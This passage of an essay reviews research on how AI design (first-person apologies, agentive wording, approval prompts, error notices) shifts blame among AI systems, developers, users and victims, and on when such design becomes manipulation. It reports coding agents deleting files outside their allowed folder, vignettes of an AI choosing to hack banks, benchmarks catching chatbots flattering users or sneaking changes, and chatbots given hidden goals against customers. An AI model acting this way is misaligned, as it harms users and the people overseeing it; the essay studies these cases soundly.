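| Reduce blame | Report the loss calmly and offer recovery | Do the same, and don't dwell on the warning | Do the same |
| Match blame to fault | Show that the permissions were too broad | Show the warning alongside the companies' choices | Explain that nobody appears to have been careless |

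All four positions reject "You approved this action" when the approval screen mentioned only test files. People who want to direct blame at companies and people who want blame to match fault would write nearly the same notice when the hosting company was careless. They disagree when the customer was careless. The first group cares most about who can answer for the harm and repair it, which is still the company. The second group cares about who deserves the blame, so it would tell the customer about the warning they ignored. Companies could easily abuse permission to do this, which is a reason to require them to show the warning exactly as it appeared.

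One can hold that blame should match fault without deciding whether a machine can deserve blame. If Altehenger and colleagues are right that some AI systems are blameworthy in a limited sense, an accurate design could let users disapprove of an agent that goes outside the folder it was told to stay in. If Placani is right that blaming current systems is a mistake, any message that invites users to blame them invites too much blame. The view conflicts most clearly with that of people who would let a system attract undeserved blame because the blame does some good, for instance as a protest.

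People who want blame to match fault have a similar conflict with people who want to reduce blame. Both sides can agree that a doctor who faced a tragic choice deserves none. They may disagree if a carmaker was careless, but a soothing message after the crash would save lives by keeping other people in automated cars that are still safer than human drivers. Someone who wants less blame for the sake of those lives could approve the message, while someone who wants blame to match fault would have to reject it or accept that accuracy sometimes matters less than its consequences.

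## What experiments show about where blame moves

All four positions rest on assumptions about how people react. Two are that design changes whom people blame and that blaming a machine reduces blame on humans. Researchers have tested both, mostly by asking people to read short invented stories and rate the parties involved.

The results suggest that design can make people blame a machine more, though the effect is small and doesn't hold for everyone. Whether humans then get less blame depends on which humans the researchers asked about. Developers seem to keep most of their blame, while users and employees can get more or less depending on who else is in the scenario.

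### Wording that presents the AI as an agent

Wording can move blame even when no computer is involved. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin. Some people read that she "toppled the candle" and set the tablecloth alight, and others read that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

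Petersen and Almor ran a similar experiment using a story about a language model called Dr. A.I., which recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the instrument version, a company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. The researchers recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and could remember the story. The students rated the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

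| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages barely differ, and the company's is slightly higher in the version that was supposed to lower it. But many students answered 0, 50 or 100, so the averages obscure much of the variation in their answers, and Petersen and Almor used a statistical model better suited to such data. In that model, the agent wording led students with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but not students with more experience.

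In the model, the agent wording also lowered the responsibility students assigned to the company. According to Petersen and Almor, that effect was stronger among students with more AI experience. So the students who assigned more responsibility to the machine were not the ones who reduced the company's responsibility the most, which is hard to explain if responsibility simply moved from the company to the machine.

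The study was small for this purpose. With 57 and 65 students in the two groups and ratings this spread out, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only differences of at least about 12 points for the company, or 18 for the AI. Both versions also told readers that the families were preparing to sue the company, so nobody could overlook the company, whereas a person using a chatbot might. "More experience" meant more than other students had, and half the students rated their own experience at 10 out of 100 or lower.

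If the result holds up, wording that makes an AI system sound like an agent mainly affects people who know little about AI. A company could then test its messages on its own staff, find no effect, and still mislead many of its customers.

Considering an AI system a tool doesn't stop people from holding it responsible either. In a 2023 study led by Louis Longin, people judged a driver who was using either an AI-powered assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reported that participants held the AI assistant, but not the ordinary instrument, partly responsible for both good and bad outcomes, even though they agreed that the assistant was only a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant used language or a sensory signal. At least for a brief warning, the presence of AI mattered more than whether it could talk. The study provides little evidence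 about chatbots with names and personalities, which are very different from a brief warning.

People may also assign credit differently from blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) cites research in which people gave an AI system more responsibility for creating a painting when they read about it as a human-like agent rather than a tool. Creating a painting harms no one, so this finding may not apply to blame, though it is often taken as evidence about it.

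### What the system seems able to do

Users also judge how clever a product is by its marketing and interface. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested whether an AI system's sophistication affects whom people blame. They gave 347 participants a story about a system that risked poisoning people with a new kind of fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were more willing to say the system knew about the risk when it seemed more capable, and more willing to blame it when they thought it knew. The results also suggested that they blamed the user less when the system was more sophisticated. The study used only one story, and participants read about the system's abilities instead of using it.

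In a 2024 study by Joo, which Carro summarises, people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This result and Kneer and Stuart's are the best support for the idea that a humanising design could protect a human from blame. But if that human is a user who escapes blame because the software seemed clever, the company that made it does not benefit.

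People will hold an AI system responsible without thinking it is aware of anything, so seeing a mind in it can't fully explain why they blame it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, respondents largely viewed AI systems and robots as unaware of their actions, regardless of their views on responsibility and punishment.

A system's freedom to act may matter more. Carro had 159 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and rate how much the system and its user were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

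| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and power, and chose hacking | 73 | 49 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI's blame score rises by 27 points and the user's falls by 37. The user ordered a crime in the first story but not in the second, so people had good reason to blame the second user less whatever they thought of the AI, and the change may not mean that blame moved from one to the other. The second and third rows make a cleaner comparison, because the AI becomes much more independent while the user does nothing worse, and neither score changes. Oddly, a user who had asked for nothing illegal still received 49 points. These results give developers little reason to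 expect that the label "autonomous" will excuse their customers.

Carro also swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, participants gave the person 87 points of blame. They gave 47 to an AI system that did the same thing on a person's orders. So when people can blame either a human or a machine for the same act, they seem to blame the human more.

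### Whether blaming the machine spares the company

Companies' critics are most likely to cite *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026). In its second study, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did various good and bad things. The assistant had strongly human-like features, weaker ones or none. People blamed it more when it was more human-like. Participants who held the AI more responsible also tended to hold the company that created it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

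Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence that responsibility is displaced from the company to the AI. The correlation across participants is strong, but it doesn't show what would happen if designers changed a home assistant, which is what they need to know.

People who blame an AI more may blame the company less, even when the AI's design has no effect on how much they blame the company. Suppose half the participants in an experiment believe that no machine can be responsible for anything, and rate the AI's blame at 10 and the company's at 90. The other half think the AI can be responsible, and rate its blame at 70 and the company's at 40. Now suppose that making the AI more human-like adds 10 points to everyone's rating of the AI and doesn't change anyone's rating of the company. If equal numbers of people in each group see the plain and human-like versions, the correlation between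 the two ratings is about −0.99, even though the design only raised blame on the AI.

Some negative correlation would also appear if people thought of responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. If three interchangeable parties shared a fixed total, the correlation between any two shares would average −0.5, because one share can rise only when the other two combined fall.

A fairer test compares the company's average rating across the versions of the assistant. If the rating drops when the assistant is more human-like, the design has shifted responsibility away from the company. The correlation makes such a drop plausible, since a human-like voice might persuade people to reason like those who already believed that machines can be responsible. But people might also blame the machine without holding the company any less responsible.

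In their first study, Mello and colleagues had 309 people talk to a chatbot and found that human-like language made people trust it more. Companies therefore have a motive to make their products sound human, whether or not doing so affects blame.

### Adding the developer to the story

Carro ran another experiment that bears more directly on developers. It reused the bank-hacking stories with 160 new participants and added the company that had made the AI. In one version, the company had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, the company had never run the tests.

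In the version where the developer ignored its own tests, people gave it 78 points of blame and gave the AI system that carried out the hacking 49. They also thought the developer was better placed than anyone to foresee the harm. In the version without tests, where the AI chose hacking by itself, people gave the AI 68 points. The developer's ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, although its blame should have been lower in the second if blaming an AI more meant blaming its developer less.

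This is better evidence about displacement than the correlation, because blame for the same developer held steady while blame for the AI rose. It isn't conclusive, since the developer's conduct also changed between versions. Skipping the tests may have seemed just as bad as ignoring them, or slightly worse, which could have hidden a small benefit to the developer.

Adding the developer reduced how much people blamed the user but not how much they blamed the AI. Blame on the user fell further when the user had asked only for money, even though in this version the user had also left the system unsupervised, which should have increased it. The comparison is between two experiments with different participants, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

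The last experiment in the series divided the AI system into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user in that story had asked only for money. Describing the system this way cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, again compared with the earlier participants, although the user's behaviour was the same. People seem to have spread the blame over more parts of the system, even though they rated each party on a separate scale and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

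A notice that describes the parts of the system might therefore protect the user, as might naming the developer. But Carro's readers learned exactly what the developer had done wrong. A customer who sees only a company's name at the bottom of an error message doesn't learn this, so the name might have no effect.

### Employees who work with an AI system

Employees may be in a worse position than users. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people about a two-member bank team that handles loans. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but nobody knows which member caused it. The employee's teammate is a human in half the stories and an AI system in the other half.

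Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible. Some imagined themselves as the employee, and others judged someone else.

| The employee and the mistake | Number of people | Employee's share with a human colleague | Employee's share with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, discriminatory lending | 302 | 41 | 48 |
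| Someone else, falsified financial information | 602, with the next row | 51 | 65 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers | | 54 | 65 |
| You, loans too large to repay | 296 | 48 | 59 |
| Someone else, discriminatory lending | 601, with the next row | 55 | 64 |
| You, discriminatory lending | | 45 | 56 |

In every row, the employee's share of the blame is around 10 points higher with an AI system. People assigned more blame even to themselves, which surprised the researchers because people usually prefer to blame somebody else. The same happened with a trivial filing error, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't seem to matter much.

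This result is easy to overinterpret. In the first experiment, participants still gave the AI system slightly more than half of the responsibility, though less than they would have given a human colleague. They used a single slider to divide responsibility between the AI and the employee, so giving less to the AI meant giving more to the employee. A participant who thought the bank was at fault for buying the system, and that neither the AI nor the employee was, had no way to record that view.

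Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as less free to make its own choices. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the employee's share. The researchers measured the perception but did not vary it, so something else could have caused both the perception and the blame. Participants saw far less of a mind in the AI than in the colleague, but how much of a mind they saw in the AI made no difference to how they divided responsibility. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but an effect that appears in all four experiments is unlikely to be chance.

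This supports the worry about moral crumple zones. It also complicates the advice to stress that an AI system is limited and under human control, because those beliefs may be what leads people to blame the employee. A bank could try naming the manager who set the approval rules and the vendor who supplied the model. Carro's results suggest that this might somewhat reduce the blame on the employee, but the lending experiments didn't give participants the option of blaming the manager or the vendor.

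### Mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI

In all these studies, people could assign some of the blame to the machine. American courts can't do that, so partway through their study, Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI system from the list of parties their mock jurors could blame.

The jurors were 199 Americans recruited online. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and the deleted business data. They first learned how American law tests for fault: whether the party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that failure, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm.

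The experiment then had three stages.

1. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the operator, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned a rule for turning fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first stage, 36% of the 190 jurors who showed that they understood the facts of both their cases put some fault on the AI system in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI more often in the two cases that Nguyen and colleagues had written so that the operator contributed to the harm than in the two where it didn't. They did so in about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, compared with 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan.

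Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for perceived agency and 0.11 for perceived experience, both compatible with no link. But Nguyen and colleagues had asked how much of a mind jurors saw in the AI systems they used in daily life, not in the ones in the cases. Someone who sees no mind in their spelling assistant may still see one in software that deletes a company's files.

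### How much blame leaked

In the second stage, once an AI system cannot be at fault, blame can move from the system to the user or victim rather than to the operator. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways.

The first treats the AI system's share as something the operator should absorb in full. If the victim's share rises by Δ*V* and the user's by Δ*U*, then

absolute leakage = Δ*V* + Δ*U*.

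The second allows for jurors who simply keep the remaining parties in the same proportions. If the AI system's share was *a* per cent, each of the other shares grows to

expected share = original share × 100 / (100 − *a*),

and only what the victim and user receive beyond that counts as leakage.

In the manuscript case, for example, an author gave a manuscript to an editor, the editor entered it into an AI system, and its contents leaked. Three jurors at first agreed on 10% of the fault for the author, 40% for the operator, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI, but they gave different answers the second time. The table shows how much the author would receive under each answer if the author had lost $100,000 and the law reduced the award by the author's share of the fault.

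| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author | Operator | Editor | Author's award | Author collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the operator | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Gave more to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The last column assumes that each party pays only for its own share.

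The third juror's answer costs the author $15,000 compared with the first juror's. The author's share of fault rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10, so absolute leakage was 25 points, more than the AI's original share. The operator's share fell. Even on the proportional measure, leakage was about 17 points. If the editor had no money, the author would collect $25,000 less than under the first juror's division.

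Across the study, jurors had blamed the AI in 97 judgments. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these, or 73%. In 23 it went only to the victim, in 31 only to the user, and in 17 to both. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (Two jurors had put all the fault on the AI, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

The gap between 73% and 27% comes mostly from people like the second juror. Whether that juror made a mistake depends on whom people ought to blame. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee will say the juror did. One juror reasoned in much this way, writing that if a machine can't be accountable "its creator should bear the burden". Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view and use it mainly to define the measure. The 27% is the better estimate of how often people became relatively harsher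 towards the user or victim.

Even that figure may be too high, because no control group answered twice with the AI still on the list. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and for a juror who had given the AI 15%, a drift of more than 1.5 points towards the victim or user could count as leakage. But the third juror moved 15 points onto a victim, which doesn't look like drift.

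Seeing how their findings affected the victim's compensation did little to change the jurors' minds. Some legal rules set a threshold, such as awarding nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their findings to get a victim past such a threshold. Among jurors who had learned one of these rules, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among the others. Across all the rules, the researchers estimated a shift of about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour. A juror who has moved blame onto the victim therefore probably won't move it back after seeing what the victim loses.

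A more basic limit is that the study did not test how an AI system's design affects blame. All the jurors read plain descriptions, which did not vary whether an AI system apologised. The study shows where blame may go after people have put it on a machine, but not whether a name or a remorseful message makes them put it there. Jurors also had to make the shares add up to 100%, which an angry customer at home does not have to do.

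### Tests that would settle the matter

No experiment has yet tested the two halves together. One group of mock jurors could read that the coding agent displayed "I'm sorry, I made a mistake", and another that it displayed "An error occurred", with all other facts identical. In each group, some jurors would have the AI on their list both times, some would have it only the first time, and some would never have it. If the apology led jurors to blame the AI more, and the victim then lost more money when the AI came off the list, the design choice to apologize would have harmed the victim. Researchers could run this experiment cheaply now.

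Participants who read a story about lost files are judging somebody else's loss. People who have lost their own files are angrier, know less about what happened, and want something done. The experiments in which robots blamed themselves or their partners were more realistic because people faced a working machine, but they lost only a game. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by studying human-like design in realistic conversations with people around the world. They measured trust and engagement, and researchers could measure blame the same way.

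The most convincing evidence would come from products in real use, after they have caused harm. Coding agents already delete files they shouldn't, so a hosting company could study whom customers blame without causing any damage itself. It could write several accurate notices, one in the first person, one that names both companies, and one that lists the causes, and show each customer one at random. Every notice would have to explain how to complain and recover the files, because it would be wrong to withhold that from some customers for an experiment.

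Researchers would then ask customers to rate how much they blame the agent, the developer, the operator and themselves on separate scales, on the day and again a month later. They should also record what customers do. A customer may say in a survey that the company is to blame but never contact it, or blame the agent but still demand a refund. Researchers could also ask what customers want to happen next. Freire and colleagues mention calls to punish AI systems by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, which would leave the people who control it unpunished.

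Such a study would need roughly 560 customers for each of two notices to detect a 5-point difference between them, if ratings vary about as much as they did in the experiments above. A large operator could manage that, but it would have a reason to withhold an embarrassing result, so outside researchers would need to publish their plan in advance and control the data.

To find out whether a notice had made customers' blame more accurate, researchers would also need an independent reviewer to examine the log of each incident, without knowing which notice the customer saw, and decide what each party had done wrong. They could then compare customers' ratings with the reviewer's findings. If the first-person notice led customers to blame the agent more, but they held the companies just as responsible and complained to them just as often, critics of human-like design would lose one of their main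 arguments. If complaints to a careless company fell, those critics would have the evidence that a correlation between two ratings can't provide.

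## When influencing blame becomes manipulation

A hosting company that tested its notices on customers would learn which wording made them blame the company least. It could use the results to fix a misleading notice, or it could send everyone the wording that protects it best. Many people would call the second use manipulation. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some common designs count as manipulation under some definitions but not others.

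### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects people's decisions in ways they are unaware of and could not easily discover, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they think. One such weakness is people's tendency to blame themselves for accidents they think they could have prevented. A customer who sees a record of herself clicking "approve" is unlikely to notice that somebody chose to show her that record and not another.

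Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people often manipulate each other openly. In one of Klenk's examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a woman called Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She could know exactly what he is doing and still feel so guilty that she cancels.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. Even a carefully planned method can be careless in this sense.

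If manipulation has to be hidden, a person who sees through the trick has not been manipulated. Klenk thinks this requirement wrongly puts the burden on victims, because it suggests that they should have been more alert and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining companies. The objection is especially strong when a company misleads a customer into blaming herself, because on this view she would also be at fault for being misled.

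Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which holds that manipulators try to give people false beliefs, unfitting emotions, or too much interest in something that hardly matters. This account describes misdirected blame well, since resentment towards the wrong party is an unfitting emotion. It works less well for nagging and peer pressure, which need not trick anybody.

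### Persuasion, nudging and lying

Suppose the hosting company wants the customer to accept part of the blame after its agent deleted her files. It has several ways to influence her.

- **Persuasion** gives her reasons that she can weigh. The company could send her the full log and argue that she ignored a clear warning.
- **A nudge** changes the setting in which she chooses but leaves her options open. The company could put the button for restoring files above the complaint form.
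- **A lie** asserts something the company believes to be false, for instance that the approval screen listed her live files.
- **Manipulation** may use only true statements, such as "You approved this action".

Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, and pointing out that some influence is inevitable does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The shove is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. For the same reason, designers cannot justify choosing an error message to mislead users by saying that every error message affects blame.

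Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has probably done the right thing. On a common view, other reasons can sometimes outweigh the presumption against manipulation. A carmaker that soothes the public after a crash could therefore admit to manipulating people and argue that the lives saved justify it. It would also have to explain why an honest method, such as publishing its crash record, would not have worked as well.

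### What people lose when a company misdirects their blame

Most familiar dark patterns push people to do something, such as buy insurance they don't need or keep a subscription they meant to cancel, and people may notice when the bill arrives. A customer who blames the wrong party usually does nothing, and because she gets no bill, she may not find out that she could have had a refund.

A user who is misled about who is at fault may not complain, because she no longer thinks there is anyone to complain to. She may also miss the deadline for a legal claim, or lose an accurate view of her own conduct. If she wrongly blames herself, she may give up a sensible way of working, and if her agent apologises for a mistake she made, she is likely to repeat it. Susser and colleagues distinguish the economic harm of manipulation from a deeper harm to people's autonomy. A customer who loses her refund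 and her understanding of what happened has suffered both.

Companies that write such notices are also judging their own conduct. A supermarket that puts expensive cereal at eye level wants to sell cereal, but it is not trying to avoid accountability. A misleading notice prevents the complaints that could have exposed what the company was doing.

### Agency laundering

Agency laundering, the charge against Facebook mentioned earlier, means escaping responsibility by attributing one's own decisions to a technology. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare it with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal income with legal income to hide its source. They say an organisation launders its agency if all of the following are true.

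1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives something else, such as a program, a procedure or another person, a causal role in that area.
3. It presents that thing as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

One example is the school district in Houston, which in 2012 set out to dismiss its least effective teachers. It scored teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary program based on pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct mistakes because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score. The teachers sued, and a federal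 court agreed that the system threatened their right to due process.

The district was responsible for hiring and firing, and it gave the program a large part in both. It defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. The district needed to defend its choice to rely on the program, but teachers who wanted to know why they had lost their jobs heard about the program's merits instead.

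Using an algorithm to influence people is not in itself laundering. Rubel and colleagues discuss two ways Uber has kept drivers on the road. The app may show a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50. They do not consider this laundering because Uber is open about what it is doing. The app may also predict that fares will rise on New Year's Eve. If enough drivers respond, fares stay normal, partly because of the prediction. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of such pricing, "The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues consider this second case laundering because Uber designed the system and used the prospect of higher fares to attract drivers.

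An organisation can launder its agency even if it did nothing else wrong, because it still avoids having to explain itself. Rubel and colleagues also warn that appealing to a responsibility gap can be a way to launder agency. A manufacturer does this if it sells a robot toy without testing whether the toy might knock over a toddler, and then says that nobody can predict a machine that learns. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist.

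### Approval prompts, warnings and remorse

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval eighty times a day, each time showing a line of code that few users can read. If the company added the prompts for safety and expected them to work, it has made a design mistake but has not manipulated anyone. If it mainly wants a record of the user's consent, and doesn't care whether the prompt gives her any reason to approve or refuse, it manipulates her on Klenk's definition. It also manipulates her on the hidden-influence definition if she believes the prompts are there to protect her.

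The term "agency laundering" describes the practice even better, because it covers cases where a person takes the blame. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee of people she knows dislike it, and when colleagues protest, she tells them that the committee decided. A user who clicks "approve" eighty times a day is in the committee's position, but with less understanding of what they are approving.

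Warnings are harder to judge because they are open and usually true. A warning that the agent can delete anything in the account, with a button for making a backup, is persuasion because it gives the user a reason to act and a way to do it. "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of every screen provides neither, and most users stop reading it after a week. If a company keeps that line only to quote it in disputes, it is hiding its purpose even though the warning is visible. Some philosophers, such as Radim Belohrad, think a hidden purpose is what makes an influence manipulative.

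The definitions differ on when staged remorse is manipulation. An agent that writes "I feel terrible about this" may give some users the false belief that it has feelings, which would be trickery. Others know that it feels nothing and still find it awkward to file a complaint, much as Janice could see through her father and still feel guilty. Because nothing is hidden from them, only a definition like Klenk's would count this as manipulation. Both kinds of definition require that somebody want the effect, and models may produce such apologies because of how developers trained them, without the developers having thought about complaints.

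### Product names and explanations

A product name that overstates what a system can do, as critics say of Tesla's names for its driver assistance, misleads people before anything goes wrong. Users rely on the system more than they should, and after an accident the company can point to a manual that told them to stay alert. The manual doesn't solve the problem. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) argues that someone who puts relevant evidence in the fine print so that people will miss it has suppressed it. But the name's effect on blame is less predictable than its effect on trust. In Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment, people seemed to blame the user less when the system was more sophisticated, so an inflated name could also make people more sympathetic to an injured driver.

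Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can misdirect blame in two ways, even though they give people information and so look like the opposite of manipulation. The paper is about explanations that a system produces after a decision, such as a list of the factors that counted most.

One danger is that the system looks like an agent with reasons of its own. We blame people partly for their reasons, so a program that appears to state its reasons may seem like a suitable target for blame, and users may overlook its developer.

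The other danger is that the person affected appears to have been in control. Suppose a bank's software tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had offered more collateral. The message seems to give her a way to succeed next time. If she has no more collateral, it gives her no control but still leaves the impression that she failed to meet a reasonable condition. She may then blame herself and never ask why the bank set the condition where it did. The bank also chooses which factor to mention. Lima and colleagues point out that this choice lets designers put their own interests first, and that dark patterns can therefore appear in explanations as well as in buttons and menus.

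Lima and colleagues support these claims with other people's research but did not test them experimentally, so it is unclear how often explanations shift blame in practice. Their advice is sensible even if the effect is small. They want developers to prefer models that people can understand from the start, to test explanations on the people who will receive them, and to avoid wording that presents the algorithm as an agent. They also want binding regulation, because a company could offer explanations as an easy substitute for it.

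### Tests for manipulative chatbots

Researchers have begun to measure dark patterns in what chatbots write. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used 660 prompts to try to provoke six of them:

- favouring the developer's own products;
- encouraging the user to form a friendship with the chatbot;
- flattering the user's opinions;
- posing as a human;
- producing harmful content;
- changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it ("sneaking").

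They ran the prompts on 14 models and had three of them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, grade all the answers, which risks bias. For example, when the answers might favour a developer's own products, the Gemini grader judged Gemini models more leniently than the other two did. On average, a dark pattern appeared in 48% of conversations. The rate ranged from 13% for flattery to 79% for sneaking, and the average for each model fell between 30% and 61%. These figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke it, and all 14 models are now old.

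No category in DarkBench concerns blame, so a chatbot could pass all of its tests and still tell each customer that a deletion was her own fault. Later tests are broader in other ways. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm, and *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulation over several turns of conversation, since a single reply can look harmless.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) comes closest to the problem of blame. It examines whether an auditor who can't see inside a customer-service chatbot could detect that its operator has given it a hidden goal that goes against the customer's interests. The dataset covers 15 models from five families. The question is practical because third-party chatbot plugins already run on more than 10,000 websites. Researchers could adapt the method by telling half of the chatbots to keep complaints down after a failure,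 then checking whether an auditor could identify those chatbots from their conversations.

### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Kran and colleagues mention the ban but omit this harm threshold, which makes the ban sound much wider than it is.

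A design that only changes blame would probably not meet these conditions. A customer who is angry with the agent when she should be angry with the company has changed her attitude but has not yet made a decision. If she doesn't ask for a €20 refund as a result, she has arguably made one, but has hardly suffered significant harm. A small firm that gave up a claim for a lost database would have a better case. Even then, a fixed notice from the company's lawyers might fall outside the ban because the AI system did not produce it.

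The Digital Services Act has no such harm threshold. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A company that only hosts websites generally isn't one, so this rule wouldn't cover the notice about the deleted files either. It might apply to a large marketplace whose chatbot talked buyers out of complaining.

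The rule on interfaces also does not apply to practices covered by the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which may be more useful to consumers. That law covers misleading conduct after a sale and protects decisions such as whether to exercise a contractual right, so a notice that misled a consumer into not claiming a refund could break it. But all three laws concern people's decisions. None of them clearly covers a company that changes only whom users blame, though duties to disclose facts may limit what the company can leave out.

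### A true message that lowers complaints

The hardest case is a message that contains no falsehood. Suppose the hosting company tests two accurate notices on 1,000 customers each. Notice A gives the number of deleted files and mentions that the company had let the agent delete anything in the account. Notice B gives the same number and a link for restoring the files, but leaves out the permissions. 120 customers complain after reading A, and 80 complain after reading B. The company chooses B because it led to fewer complaints.

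Breakey describes a similar case between two people. Anna is arguing for abortion rights with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", because Anna offers good arguments for something she sincerely believes but controls which facts Bob considers. He thinks it is usually wrong, since Bob did not agree to it and would want to judge all the evidence for himself. If the hosting company sincerely believes that the customer was at fault, and leaves out the permissions because it thinks she would make too much of them, it is doing what Anna did. If it doesn't believe she was at fault, it has even less of an excuse.

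Breakey allows some exceptions. People with limited time or space may concentrate on what they consider most important, but one more sentence about permissions would have fitted on the screen. Bob would also have no complaint if he had good reason to expect one-sided arguments, as we do from a salesperson or a defence lawyer. But an automatic notice looks like a report of what happened rather than advocacy, even if, as the company might reply, everyone knows businesses defend themselves.

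Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a method passes if it would still work with the other person knowing about it. Suppose notice B ended with "We chose this version because fewer people complain after reading it." Few customers would mind if complaints had fallen because they used the link and got their files back, but if the reason was that they never learned about the permissions, the added sentence would stop the notice from working. The company therefore needs to know why complaints fell, and should reject the notice if it made customers with good grounds less likely to complain.

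Finally, suppose both notices contain every relevant fact and B only changes their order. Breakey would not call this rational manipulation, because the company has suppressed nothing. By Klenk's definition, it is still manipulation if the company chose the order only by the number of complaints, because it did not care whether the order helped customers see what they had reason to think. Klenk's verdict seems right to the extent that the same procedure would have picked a misleading notice just as readily. Letting software run the test and pick the winner would not excuse the company, because somebody told the software to minimise complaints. A manager who says "the test chose the wording" is obscuring that decision.

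## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

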